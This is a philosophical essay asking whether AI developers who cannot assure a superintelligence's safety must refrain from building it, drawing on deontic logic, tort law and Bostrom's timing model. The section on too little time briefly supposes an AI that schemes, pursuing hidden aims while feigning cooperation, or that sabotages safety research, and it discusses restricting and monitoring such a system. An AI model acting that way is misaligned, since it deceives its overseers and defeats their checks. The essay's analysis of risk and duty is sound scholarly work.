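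The guarantee that Yampolskiy rejects is also very strong. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a 2024 remark in which he compares it to a perpetual motion machine. Such a "perpetual safety device" would ensure that each new version of a system that endlessly rewrites itself is as safe as the last. Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year allows some risk, so it does not require this guarantee.

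Yampolskiy's guess about the odds is a bigger problem for Russell's limit than his impossibility claim. In a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt recounts a debate with Yampolskiy, who said that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2. If he is right, developers are far from meeting Russell's limit, even though no theorem shows that meeting it is impossible.

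Some people do ask for more than favorable odds. Hunt argues that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small, so we must pause rather than accept merely probabilistic solutions. Nautilus' *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette* likewise rejects "only probabilistic confidence" when the stakes are so high. The impossibility arguments have force against these demands, because nobody can be certain how a machine will behave in the real world. When Hunt put the point to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike replied that nothing real is perfect and there is only "good enough" and "not good enough".

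Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting work on superintelligence, don't ask for proof that AI is safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because it would rest on assumptions about the physical world that might be false. For example, a circuit diagram may seem to prove that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell, but attackers have altered such cells by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side. They approve of taking justified risks, but they compare AI to a car careening toward a cliff rather than one with faulty seatbelts.

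Yudkowsky also accepts that building a safe superintelligence may be possible in principle. He thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future might well contain simple methods for doing it. He is pessimistic because we don't have that textbook, and researchers would have to succeed on their first try with a system able to kill everyone, whereas scientists normally learn from their failures.

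In a statement that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, calls for AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann warns that this may never happen. His warning follows from his results if "solved" means a guarantee that holds in all conditions. If it means that we could justify taking the remaining risk, his results don't show whether the problem can be solved.

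A requirement most clearly can't be met when meeting it is mathematically impossible. If ought implies can, nobody has ever had a duty to meet such a requirement. But the requirements that the theorems rule out are far more demanding than what Russell or Yudkowsky and Soares ask for.

### Not knowing how

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argues that you can be unable to do something because you don't know how. She cannot beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, at chess. She can make each move in many series of moves, at least one of which would beat him, but she doesn't know which moves to make. She uses this idea to argue against the theory that we always ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. We usually don't know which action that is, so she thinks we cannot do what the theory demands, and if ought implies can, the theory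 is false.

Erik Carlson, in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), doubts that not knowing how to do something makes us unable to do it. His example is a safe whose combination you don't know. You can dial any ten digits, so you can dial the right ones, and that would open the safe. Andrić (2016) agrees with Howard-Snyder that ignorance can make us unable to do something, but not with her conclusion about objective consequentialism. Eric Wiland gives the example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. You can type every word of it, but nobody would say that you are able to write it.

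A safety case is a document, so if a sound one exists for some AI system, an engineer could physically type it. But an engineer who has no idea what it would contain is not able to produce it in any sense that matters here. A developer's ignorance can therefore be a real inability. This also fits Vranas's version of "ought implies can", since he counts know-how as part of ability.

Howard-Snyder suggests in one place that you can do something if choosing to do it makes success very likely, and in another that trying need only make success significantly more likely. Suppose a serious research program would raise an AI company's chance of producing a sound safety case from almost nothing to 30 percent. The company would then be able to produce one by the looser standard but not by the stricter one. Either way, it is able to do the research. Howard-Snyder adds that ignorance does not excuse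 agents whose own failings caused it.

### Safe, and shown to be safe

A developer may know too little to show that a system is safe and still be able to make a safe one. Suppose a company builds ten systems by the same method. Eight are safe and two are dangerous, but no test can tell them apart. The company can say only that each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If the law demands 99 percent, the company cannot meet the requirement for any of the ten, including the eight that are safe. A developer who says that its system is probably safe but can't be proven safe may therefore be right.

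*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why it is so hard to show that a system is safe. Most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, which a single success may be enough to show. Safety researchers have to show that nobody can make the system do certain things, even in conditions they haven't tested. If a system passes 99.9 percent of its tests, they learn more from the 0.1 percent it fails.

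OpenAI was in a related position in August 2026. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in the company's own framework. If a regulator had required OpenAI to rule out those capabilities, the company could not have complied, even if the system lacked them.

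### Too little time

Suppose that in January 2027 a company plans to release a system in January 2029, but the research for the assurance it needs will take until January 2033. If the requirement is "give the assurance by January 2029", the company cannot meet it. It has the skill to do the research but lacks the opportunity, because there is too little time. If the requirement is "give the assurance before release", the company can meet it by releasing the system in 2033. It cannot do so and also keep its planned release date, but it chose that date itself.

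The example assumes that six years will be enough. If nobody knows whether the research will ever succeed, the company's real problem is ignorance, and it may be no better off after waiting until 2033.

Developers may soon face a deadline much like this one. A high-assurance safety case would show that a company has, for example, less than a 0.25 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. If AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrives within four years, companies will probably not have such a case ready. They would need to protect the system from theft by the most capable governments and deal with scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden aims while pretending to cooperate. Even if unusually favorable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 3 percent, the company would still have to cut the risk twelvefold, perhaps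 by restricting and monitoring the AI so tightly that it could do no great damage even while scheming. Researchers might instead learn to fully understand the AI's internal workings, but they are unlikely to manage that in four years.

AI might speed up the research. A year at triple the usual pace would add two years' worth of work, and a year at ten times the usual pace would add nine more. Even if delays and other frictions wasted half of this, the company in the example would gain five or six years, more than the four it lacks. But most of the gain would come from the faster AI, and the company would first have to show that this AI was not sabotaging the safety research. These are much stronger reasons to doubt that companies can give the assurance in four years than that they could in twenty.

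### Help from outside the company

Protecting a model's weights from theft may be beyond any single company. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and a thief who has them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, sets out five security levels. At the highest, SL5, defenses could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*). RAND found that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic has since cited this finding. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most AI companies at level two or three and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national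 effort to reach it.

More recent work gives a clearer picture of SL5 but doesn't make it look any easier for one company to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a detailed design for SL5 facilities that would run trained models. Somebody still has to build these facilities, and they wouldn't by themselves protect the places where developers train models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting the research ideas behind the models against highly capable states might take government support and years of preparation.

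A company that can meet a safety requirement only with help lacks the opportunity to do so until help is available, just as a chess player without a willing opponent lacks the opportunity to play. Once someone, such as a government, offers that help, the company is able to meet the requirement, even if it turns the offer down.

### Too expensive

Many things that developers call infeasible are possible but require sacrifices. RAND's measures for protecting research ideas include isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on remote work and travel. A company could start on much of this next week, though its engineers would strongly object. The output filter that Melo and colleagues describe makes a system slower and possibly less accurate. A developer could also build a narrower system that is easier to check, and give up the profits of a general one.

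By Brennan and Southwood's test, a company is able to do any of these things that it would succeed at if it tried. Managers may sincerely say that they "can't" adopt a precaution because it would cost so much that the company would fall behind its rivals. They are then in the same position as the father who stays in bed. They may have far better reasons than he does, but these are reasons for not doing something they are able to do.

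## If safety cannot be assured, does a duty not to build remain?

Suppose that a developer would pay any price for the required assurance but really cannot give it, because nobody knows how. Whether it may build all the same depends on what kind of requirement it is under, and the usual wording, "developers must assure safety", leaves that open. Write B for "the developer builds the system", A for "the developer gives the required assurance", O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permissible that". The requirement could then be any of these:

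| Kind of requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Free-standing duty | The developer must give the assurance. | O(A) |
| Conditional duty | The developer must see to it that, if it builds, it gives the assurance. | O(B → A) |
| Triggered duty | If the developer builds, it comes under a duty to give the assurance. | B → O(A) |
| Condition of permission | The developer may build only if it gives the assurance. | P(B) → A |

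A developer that builds a system and assures its safety complies with all four, so it rarely matters which one we mean if assurance is possible. But they have very different consequences if it is impossible.

### What impossibility does to each requirement

The free-standing duty lapses, if ought implies can. Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, illustrates the reasoning with Ray, whom a burglar has tied to a chair. A friend calls through the window that Ray ought to phone the police, and Ray answers that he can't. With ◇A for "the developer can bring about A", the developer's version of Ray's answer is:

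1. O(A) → ◇A
2. ¬◇A
3. So ¬O(A)

B doesn't appear in any of these lines, so nothing follows about building. Similarly, Ray's inability to phone the police doesn't entitle him to tell the burglar where the jewelry is. A free-standing duty would also be odd to impose on developers, since a company that never built anything would breach it.

The conditional duty doesn't lapse. A developer breaches it only by building without assurance, so it can always comply by not building. Impossibility takes away one of the two ways of complying and leaves the other. Write □ for "true in every course of action open to the developer":

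1. O(B → A)
2. □¬A
3. □((B → A) → ¬B), which follows from line 2
4. So O(¬B)

By line 3, the developer can comply only by not building, because A is out of reach. Line 4 infers from this a duty not to build. That inference relies on a principle about obligation that some philosophers reject, and the next part of this section examines it.

With the triggered duty, something odd happens. If we keep both the rule and ought implies can, we get:

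1. B → O(A)
2. ¬O(A), because A is impossible
3. So ¬B

Line 3 is a prediction that the developer won't build, not a ban on building, and reflecting on a rule can't establish that prediction. If the developer does build, then either the rule or "ought implies can" is false. Someone who wants to keep "ought implies can" therefore has to restrict the rule to developers who can give the assurance. The rule then doesn't apply to this developer, and nothing else in it counts against building.

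Logicians often prefer to write such a duty as O(A/B), "given B, A is obligatory", but the duty still fails in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out an account on which O(A/B) is true only if A and B are both true in at least one of the situations under consideration. If those are the situations the developer can bring about, A and B are never both true, so O(A/B) is false.

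The argument that the requirement lapses works only if the requirement is a triggered duty. Even then, it shows only that this requirement doesn't forbid building. Another duty might, such as the general duty not to endanger people.

The condition of permission gives the shortest derivation:

1. P(B) → A
2. ¬A
3. So ¬P(B)

If building is not permissible, not building is obligatory, so O(¬B) follows. The derivation does not use ought implies can, and it requires only that assurance is missing, not that it is impossible. If assurance is also impossible, the only difference is that the developer cannot lift the ban.

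The conditional duty and the condition of permission lead to different judgments when assurance is possible but late. Suppose a company builds a system in March and completes a sound safety case in June. It has complied with a conditional duty that sets no deadline, but under a condition of permission it acted wrongly by building in March, before safety was assured.

Both cases lead to a duty not to build, and ought implies can applies to that duty too. If the developer could not stop, because of a race or because stopping requires others to cooperate, anyone who accepts the principle would have to say that this duty lapses as well.

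### Dessert and masks

People often use the same words for different kinds of requirement. "If you come to dinner, bring a dessert" is a triggered duty. If all the shops are closed, your host will still want you to come, and coming without a dessert does no harm that staying at home would have prevented. "If you visit the cancer ward, wear a mask" has the same form, but a visitor who finds the box of masks empty ought to stay outside, because going in without one may infect the patients, which is exactly what the rule is meant to prevent.

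Some rules for AI developers are probably like the dessert. If the law requires developers to upload test results to a government website, and the website is permanently down, it would be strange to conclude that nobody may build anything. But an assurance requirement is like the mask, or the brakes on a car, because it is there to protect other people. Russell's proposal is a condition of permission, since he wants the assurance to come before release.

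The logic is then simple, and the conclusion depends on whether assurance really is a condition for being allowed to build. A statute can make it one. The moral version of the condition is the premise that building such a system without assurance is wrong, which no derivation can establish. The derivations do establish that someone who accepts this premise doesn't have to give it up on learning that assurance is impossible.

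### From the conditional duty to a duty not to build

The last step in the argument for the conditional duty used a principle that Blumberg and Hawthorne state in *Inheritance*: if p entails q, then "ought p" entails "ought q". For example, if you ought to wash and dry the dishes, you ought to wash them. The argument needs a slightly stronger version, because "the developer complies" entails "the developer does not build" only given what the developer is able to do. Kiesewetter defends a closely related principle in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, that we ought to take the necessary means to whatever we ought to do.

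Two well-known examples cast doubt on Inheritance. One comes from the philosopher Alf Ross. Suppose you ought to mail a letter. Mailing it entails mailing it or burning it, so by Inheritance, you ought to mail it or burn it. That sounds as if you could do your duty by burning it.

The other example is Professor Procrastinate, the only person fully qualified to review a certain book. If he accepts the invitation, he will almost certainly never write the review, which would be the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less expert but more reliable will write it. It seems that he ought to accept and write, since that would be best, but many people deny that he ought to accept.

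Blumberg and Hawthorne object that "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds bad. If Inheritance were simply false, that sentence should sound fine. They think Inheritance is valid when certain background assumptions hold, and that these assumptions explain why "he ought to accept" sounds false.

Neither example seriously weakens the derivation about building. In both, the inference goes from one act to a broader description that also covers something bad, such as burning the letter or accepting and then not writing. But when assurance is impossible, the courses of action in which the developer satisfies "if B then A" are exactly those in which it does not build. So the derivation needs only the weaker assumption that "ought" applies equally to two descriptions that cover the same options. This assumption holds even on some theories that reject Inheritance.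 On one of them, "ought p" means that p has a higher expected value than its negation. If the probability of A is zero, "if B then A" and "not B" have the same expected value, and so do their negations, so the developer ought to satisfy one if it ought to satisfy the other.

If assurance is unlikely but possible, the conditional duty alone again doesn't rule out building. A developer with a 5 percent chance of finding the assurance after it starts to build could comply by building and being lucky. A critic would have to argue either that the developer shouldn't take the chance at those odds, or that building is permitted only once the developer has the assurance.

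The Professor Procrastinate case is more of a problem for enthusiasts who want to build superintelligence. They sometimes argue that we ought to build safe superintelligence, because of all the good it would do, and so we ought to build superintelligence. This argument has the same form as "he ought to accept the review and write it, so he ought to accept it". A developer that will probably build the system and never make it safe is in the professor's position, so anyone who thinks the professor should decline the review has reason to distrust the enthusiasts' argument.

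### What a developer that builds anyway still owes

Many developers will build whatever their duties are. We then need to know what they should do next, and it is surprisingly hard to say this without contradiction. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in 1963 with a story about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
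3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The story makes sense, but lines 1 and 2 seem to imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbors he is coming, and lines 3 and 4 seem to imply that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, allows both inferences if we translate the sentences in the most natural way. It also rules out contradictory obligations, so the story is inconsistent in this logic.

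Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which tells someone what to do given that they have done, or will do, something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologize, and if you return your library books late, you must pay a fine. A similar story for AI would be:

1. The developer ought not to build the system.
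2. It ought to be that, if it doesn't build, it doesn't warn the public about a dangerous new system.
3. If it builds, it ought to warn the public.
4. It builds.

Here too we seem to get both a duty to warn and a duty not to warn. The step from lines 1 and 2 is called deontic detachment because it starts from what the developer ought to do, and the step from lines 3 and 4 is called factual detachment because it starts from what the developer does. Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* describes how some logics of conditional obligation keep the first and others keep the second.

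One approach is to rank the possible situations. Suppose the best is one in which the developer doesn't build and raises no false alarm, building with a warning is much worse, and building without a warning is worse still. Without qualification, the developer ought to do what it does in the best situation overall, so it ought not to build. Given that it builds, it ought to do what it does in the best of the situations in which it builds, so it ought to warn. The two statements don't conflict, just as a doctor can tell a patient not to smoke and also, if they do smoke, not to do it in bed.

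Many logicians allow a conditional duty to become a plain duty only once its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. A developer that ought to warn if it builds doesn't come under a plain duty to warn just because it is going to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who will kill his mother, although he could easily not do so. If he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. If the fact that he will kill her were enough to make this a plain duty, he would now be obligated to kill his mother gently, which is absurd.

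A common line of thought in AI companies is that since they are going to build these systems anyway, their duty is to build them as carefully as possible. As long as the project can still be stopped, this is the same mistake as "I am going to kill her, so my duty is to be gentle". If they do build, they ought to build carefully, and this may be very useful advice. But if a company's duty was not to build, building carefully does not fulfill it.

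Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download and run, nobody can take them back. The company then clearly has successor duties: it should warn people, help limit the damage and compensate those it has harmed. Vranas describes a similar case, in which a man boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before he is due to marry a woman in Boston. He can no longer keep his promise, but he owes her at least an apology. Careful monitoring after release doesn't make the release permissible, just as the apology doesn't make it acceptable to have boarded the plane.

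What counts as settled is disputed. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish what is fixed given the decisions people have made from what would be fixed whatever they decided. On their theory, if you have decided to break a promise you could still keep, you actually ought to apologize, although ideally you ought to keep the promise and have nothing to apologize for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these obligations is supposed to guide your actions.

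For AI, the answer may depend on who is asking. A regulator that can't stop a determined company can reasonably treat the company's decision as a fact and plan around it, but the company can't do the same because the decision is its own and can still be changed.

### Doing nothing, doing well and doing badly

It may seem odd that a developer is allowed to do nothing but not allowed to build a system that could cure diseases, just because it can't properly assure the system's safety. Moral philosophers have studied the same pattern in cases of rescue. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) discusses an example by Joe Horton in which two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one child by losing both your arms, or save both children by losing both your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems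 wrong because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. Together, these judgments seem to imply that you should save nobody rather than only one child, which Horton calls the all or nothing problem.

So it is coherent to say that someone may do nothing or do the whole job, but may not do half of it. For a developer, the three options would be not building, building with assurance of safety, and building without it.

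However, the rescue case also suggests a new argument for lapse, which is better than the argument from ought implies can. If you can't reach the second child, it is no longer wrong to save only one. Pummer accepts this, and surely rightly, because taking away the best option can make the next best permissible. A developer might say the same about AI. If it can't build with assurance, it has nothing better to offer than building without assurance, so doing that becomes permissible.

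Whether this works depends on why it was wrong to save only one child. It was wrong because you would have let the other die for no reason. If you can't save the other child, you have a good reason, and saving one is a heroic rescue that is much better than doing nothing. In another of Pummer's examples, you may say something nice or say nothing, but you may not say something nasty. If you can't think of anything nice to say, the nasty remark is still wrong, because it was worse than silence and not merely worse than a compliment.

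Whether the duty remains therefore depends on whether building without assurance is worse than not building. In the rescue, you give up your own arms, and the child left behind is no worse off than if you had stayed at home. A developer that builds without assurance exposes billions of people to a danger that they would not otherwise face and that most of them have not accepted. That looks more like the nasty remark than the rescue. Someone who thinks the benefits outweigh the danger will disagree, but their objection rests on competing reasons to build, not on the impossibility of assurance.

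Pummer also argues that the next best option can be conditionally permissible even while the best one is available, meaning that you may take it if you are not going to take the best. In one of his cases, you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or a second button that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Either button drops you into a pit of hot coals, where you die in agony. Pressing the first is wrong, because you could also save the foot with no greater sacrifice. But it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to press the second button that they must let all the children die.

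Pummer grants these permissions only where the next best option is not worse than doing nothing. A developer who is not going to give the assurance would have a similar permission to build without it only if doing so were not worse than not building. Suppose you could give up both arms to save one child's arm, or make the same sacrifice to save that arm and another child's life. Pummer thinks saving only the arm would be so disrespectful to the child whose life you could have saved that it is arguably worse than doing nothing. In that case, if you are not going to save the life, you ought to do nothing.

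### Taking on what you cannot do safely

Courts have long dealt with people who could not safely do what they had undertaken. Roman law is a good test, because the idea that nobody is bound to the impossible may come from it. Bassford cites the maxim *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, "there is no obligation to do the impossible". It appears in the last part of the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian published in the sixth century. About fifty entries earlier, the same part contains the maxim *imperitia culpae adnumeratur*, "lack of skill counts as fault".

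The Roman jurist Gaius wrote that a mule driver who lacks the skill or strength to hold his mules is liable if they run over someone's slave. Gaius didn't think this unfair, because nobody should take on a task when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will be dangerous to others. The driver can't stop the mules once they bolt, but he is at fault for taking the reins, which he could have refused to do.

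German lawyers call this *Übernahmeverschulden*, fault in undertaking. It is especially important in German criminal law, where negligence depends partly on what the particular defendant was able to do. Suppose a trainee surgeon starts an operation far beyond their training, gets into difficulty and does everything they can. The trainee may be doing nothing wrong when the patient dies, but was at fault for starting if they could have recognized that the operation was beyond them. Finding a breach of duty here is consistent with ought implies can, because the trainee could have declined to operate.

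American law has a similar rule in section 299 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. An act may be negligent if the person doing it lacks the competence that a reasonable person in their position would recognize as necessary to avoid an unreasonable risk to others. California's Civil Code, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, likewise makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

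These rules fit the duty to refrain better than *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the hayrick case, does. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that "the courts of Heaven" might forgive the hayrick's owner, but that his neighbors require him to meet their standard. The legal scholar Ori Herstein has defended forgiving him. So the case may show only that the law is sometimes harsher than morality. The mule driver and the trainee surgeon are easier to blame, because each had a safe alternative and could have seen that they needed it.

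The rule has exceptions. SierraLII, an online collection of Sierra Leonean law, summarizes a case about an untrained person who tried, without pay, to refloat a sunken motor launch and tow it to safety. Such a helper need only take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in their own affairs. But the launch had already sunk and the helper was doing the owner a favor, whereas AI companies charge for their products and most of the people they put at risk have not asked them for help.

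A more important difference from AI is that someone more capable could have succeeded in these cases, whereas nobody can give the assurance that Russell asks for. Justinian's Institutes, a textbook for law students, retells the mule driver's case and blames the weak driver where a stronger man could have held the mules. An experienced surgeon could likewise have done the operation. Gaius's reason for blaming the driver seems to apply even to mules that no one could hold, but his example doesn't show that a Roman court would have agreed.

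Section 520 of the Restatement lists six factors that make an activity "abnormally dangerous", and factor (c) is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Blasting with explosives is a standard example. Those who carry on such an activity are liable for the harm it causes even if they have taken the utmost care. It is therefore no excuse that nobody could have made the activity safe, and this impossibility counts toward imposing the stricter liability.

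But section 520 doesn't prohibit blasting. A company may blast as long as it pays for the damage, so a developer could cite the section to justify building and offering to compensate victims. This might be reasonable for ordinary accidents. It can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the developer before it had paid everyone. The Restatement therefore supports the claim that inability is no excuse, but the case for a ban has to rest on the size of the possible harm.

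### Was the condition badly drawn?

A developer may reply that a condition nobody can meet must be a bad one. Whoever wrote it, the developer may argue, presumably wanted companies to build safe systems, not to stop building, so if no company can comply, it makes sense to change the condition.

Sometimes this is correct. A rule that no bridge may open until its engineers have shown that it can carry a million times its expected load would be foolish, and nobody could comply with it. But a rule made in 1850 that nobody may sell tickets for a flying machine until its makers have shown that it can stay in the air would have been excellent, even though nobody could have complied with that either. So the bridge rule is bad because it demands far more than safety requires, not because it is impossible to meet. It would still be bad if engineers found a way to comply at enormous expense.

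So the objection is about the content of the standard and doesn't rely on "ought implies can". To make it, a developer has to argue that a system could be safe enough without meeting the condition, for instance that a risk of one in a million per year would be acceptable and that one in 100 million is needlessly strict. Whether this is true depends on how much risk people should have to bear, and the developer can't establish it by pointing out that its own systems don't meet the condition.

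An impossible safety requirement can still be evidence that legislators made a mistake. If they expected most companies to comply within a year and then learn that none can, they have imposed a ban without meaning to. They should then decide openly whether to keep the ban or relax the rule, depending on how dangerous the systems are. China's rule that AI systems must output true information may have been such a mistake, if regulators did not know what language models can do, or it may have been a deliberate ban.

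The objection is most convincing against a demand for complete certainty. No system could ever meet that demand, so it would forbid harmless systems along with dangerous ones. The remedy is to replace it with a condition that tolerates a small risk. A developer that can't meet that condition either still must not build.

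## Can the case for building outweigh the duty not to build?

A developer can accept a duty not to build without assurance and still build, if it thinks something else matters more. The usual justifications are that people will die because of the delay, that someone less careful would build the system anyway, and that nobody can ask more of a developer than its best.

### Lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, has also made the most careful case against long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse aging. He thinks building one is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made.

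His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have on average 40 years left to live. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

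Bostrom then allows for waiting, during which safety research lowers the risk but people go on dying. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research lowers the risk. It follows from his formula for the best launch date that, if the risk starts out higher than this, people should wait until it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

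and then launch. If research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 32 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, humanity would wait about nine years and then accept nearly a one-in-three chance of extinction. Even if research removed 70 percent of the remaining risk each year, the launch point would be about 2 percent, vastly more than Russell would allow.

Bostrom's more elaborate models include impatience, risk aversion, and safety tests. In these models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study.

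Some of the assumptions make delay look more harmful than it is. The model uses a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The first years of a delay would therefore bring less than a third as many deaths as the model implies. In the model, the death rate also falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom doubts that slightly weaker AI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. A superintelligence might design better treatments, but someone would still have to test and distribute them.

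It is also unclear how many of the benefits require a superintelligence. In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) argues that weaker and more transparent systems could provide nearly all the benefits people really want, and that humanity could develop the rest later, deliberately. This matters because Bostrom accepts that a coming breakthrough against aging would make delay much less harmful. If people expected to stay healthy anyway, it might make sense to wait 50 years. But nobody knows which treatments need a superintelligence, so Aguirre's "nearly all" and Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years are both guesses.

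The biggest assumption is that only people alive today count. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he would not argue that the narrower view is correct, and that he is working out one part of a complicated moral question. The paper states that its analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. The analysis therefore gives a developer a strong reason to take delay seriously, but not permission to launch at 32 percent.

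### Risking the lives of people who have not agreed

The mathematician Olle Häggström begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

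Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI deciding whether to release a new model. The release would do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could kill everyone on Earth, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. Unlike the driver, Altman also doesn't ask the people he would put at risk.

Some people would accept a small risk of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. He does not give his own Faust parameter, but he judges the present risk to be well above 10 percent and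 thinks developers have to show that it is small.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's timing paper, Häggström objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. This is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon normally asks the patient first. By Bostrom's own account, people who are old, sick or poor would generally do better with an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable would do better with a later one. Launching a superintelligence would subject all of them to the same operation at once, whether or not they are ill.

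Bostrom's defenders can reply that a ban also affects people who have not agreed to it. A dying woman who would gladly take the gamble loses her only chance. Her loss is real, but we don't usually think it entitles someone to gamble with everybody else's life. Suppose a doctor has an untested drug that works only if it goes into a town's water supply, where it will either cure or kill every resident. Some of the dying would want the doctor to go ahead, and the average resident might gain years of life in expectation, but it would still be wrong for the doctor to do it without asking the town.

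Häggström admits that hardly any large technological project could go ahead if every individual had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote would not fully answer the complaint of those who voted no, especially if the risk were 10 or 20 percent, but it would be much fairer than leaving the decision to a handful of companies. The point about consent gives a strong reason to think that the developer isn't entitled to decide for everyone else whether the benefits outweigh the duty to refrain, though it doesn't prove that the benefits could never outweigh that duty.

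### "Someone worse will build it anyway"

A developer may reply that refusing to build would not protect anyone, because a rival would build the system instead. Philosophers call this the no-difference argument. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) discuss the version that the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines: it would be better if nobody did this sort of thing, but it makes no difference whether I do it. Glover's paper, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003) in its Polish translation, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would be better off not pursuing this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if they don't.

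For an AI developer, the argument would be:

1. Only its consequences can make an act wrong.
2. If we don't build this system, someone else will, and the consequences will be no better.
3. So it is not wrong for us to build it.

Glover defends the consequentialist view in line 1. Careful developers usually go further than line 2 and claim that the other builder would be more reckless, which would make the consequences worse. If they are right, a consequentialist might conclude that these developers should build, not just that they may.

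The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected line 1. His *Against Utilitarianism* contains a well-known story about George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

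Utilitarianism, the theory that we should always bring about the greatest overall welfare, implies that George should take the job. Williams thinks this is wrong, and gives his full argument in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). Utilitarianism holds George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, whereas Williams thinks that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may also have built his life partly around opposing such weapons. Williams thinks it would be absurd to expect him to drop that commitment whenever somebody else's plans change the balance of outcomes, and calls this demand an attack on George's integrity.

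An engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, but joins an AI company because the next applicant would care less about safety, is in much the same position as George. The company usually isn't in that position, because building AI is its own project and it gives up no deep commitment by going ahead. Williams's objection therefore helps the engineer more than it helps someone who wants to show that the company is acting wrongly.

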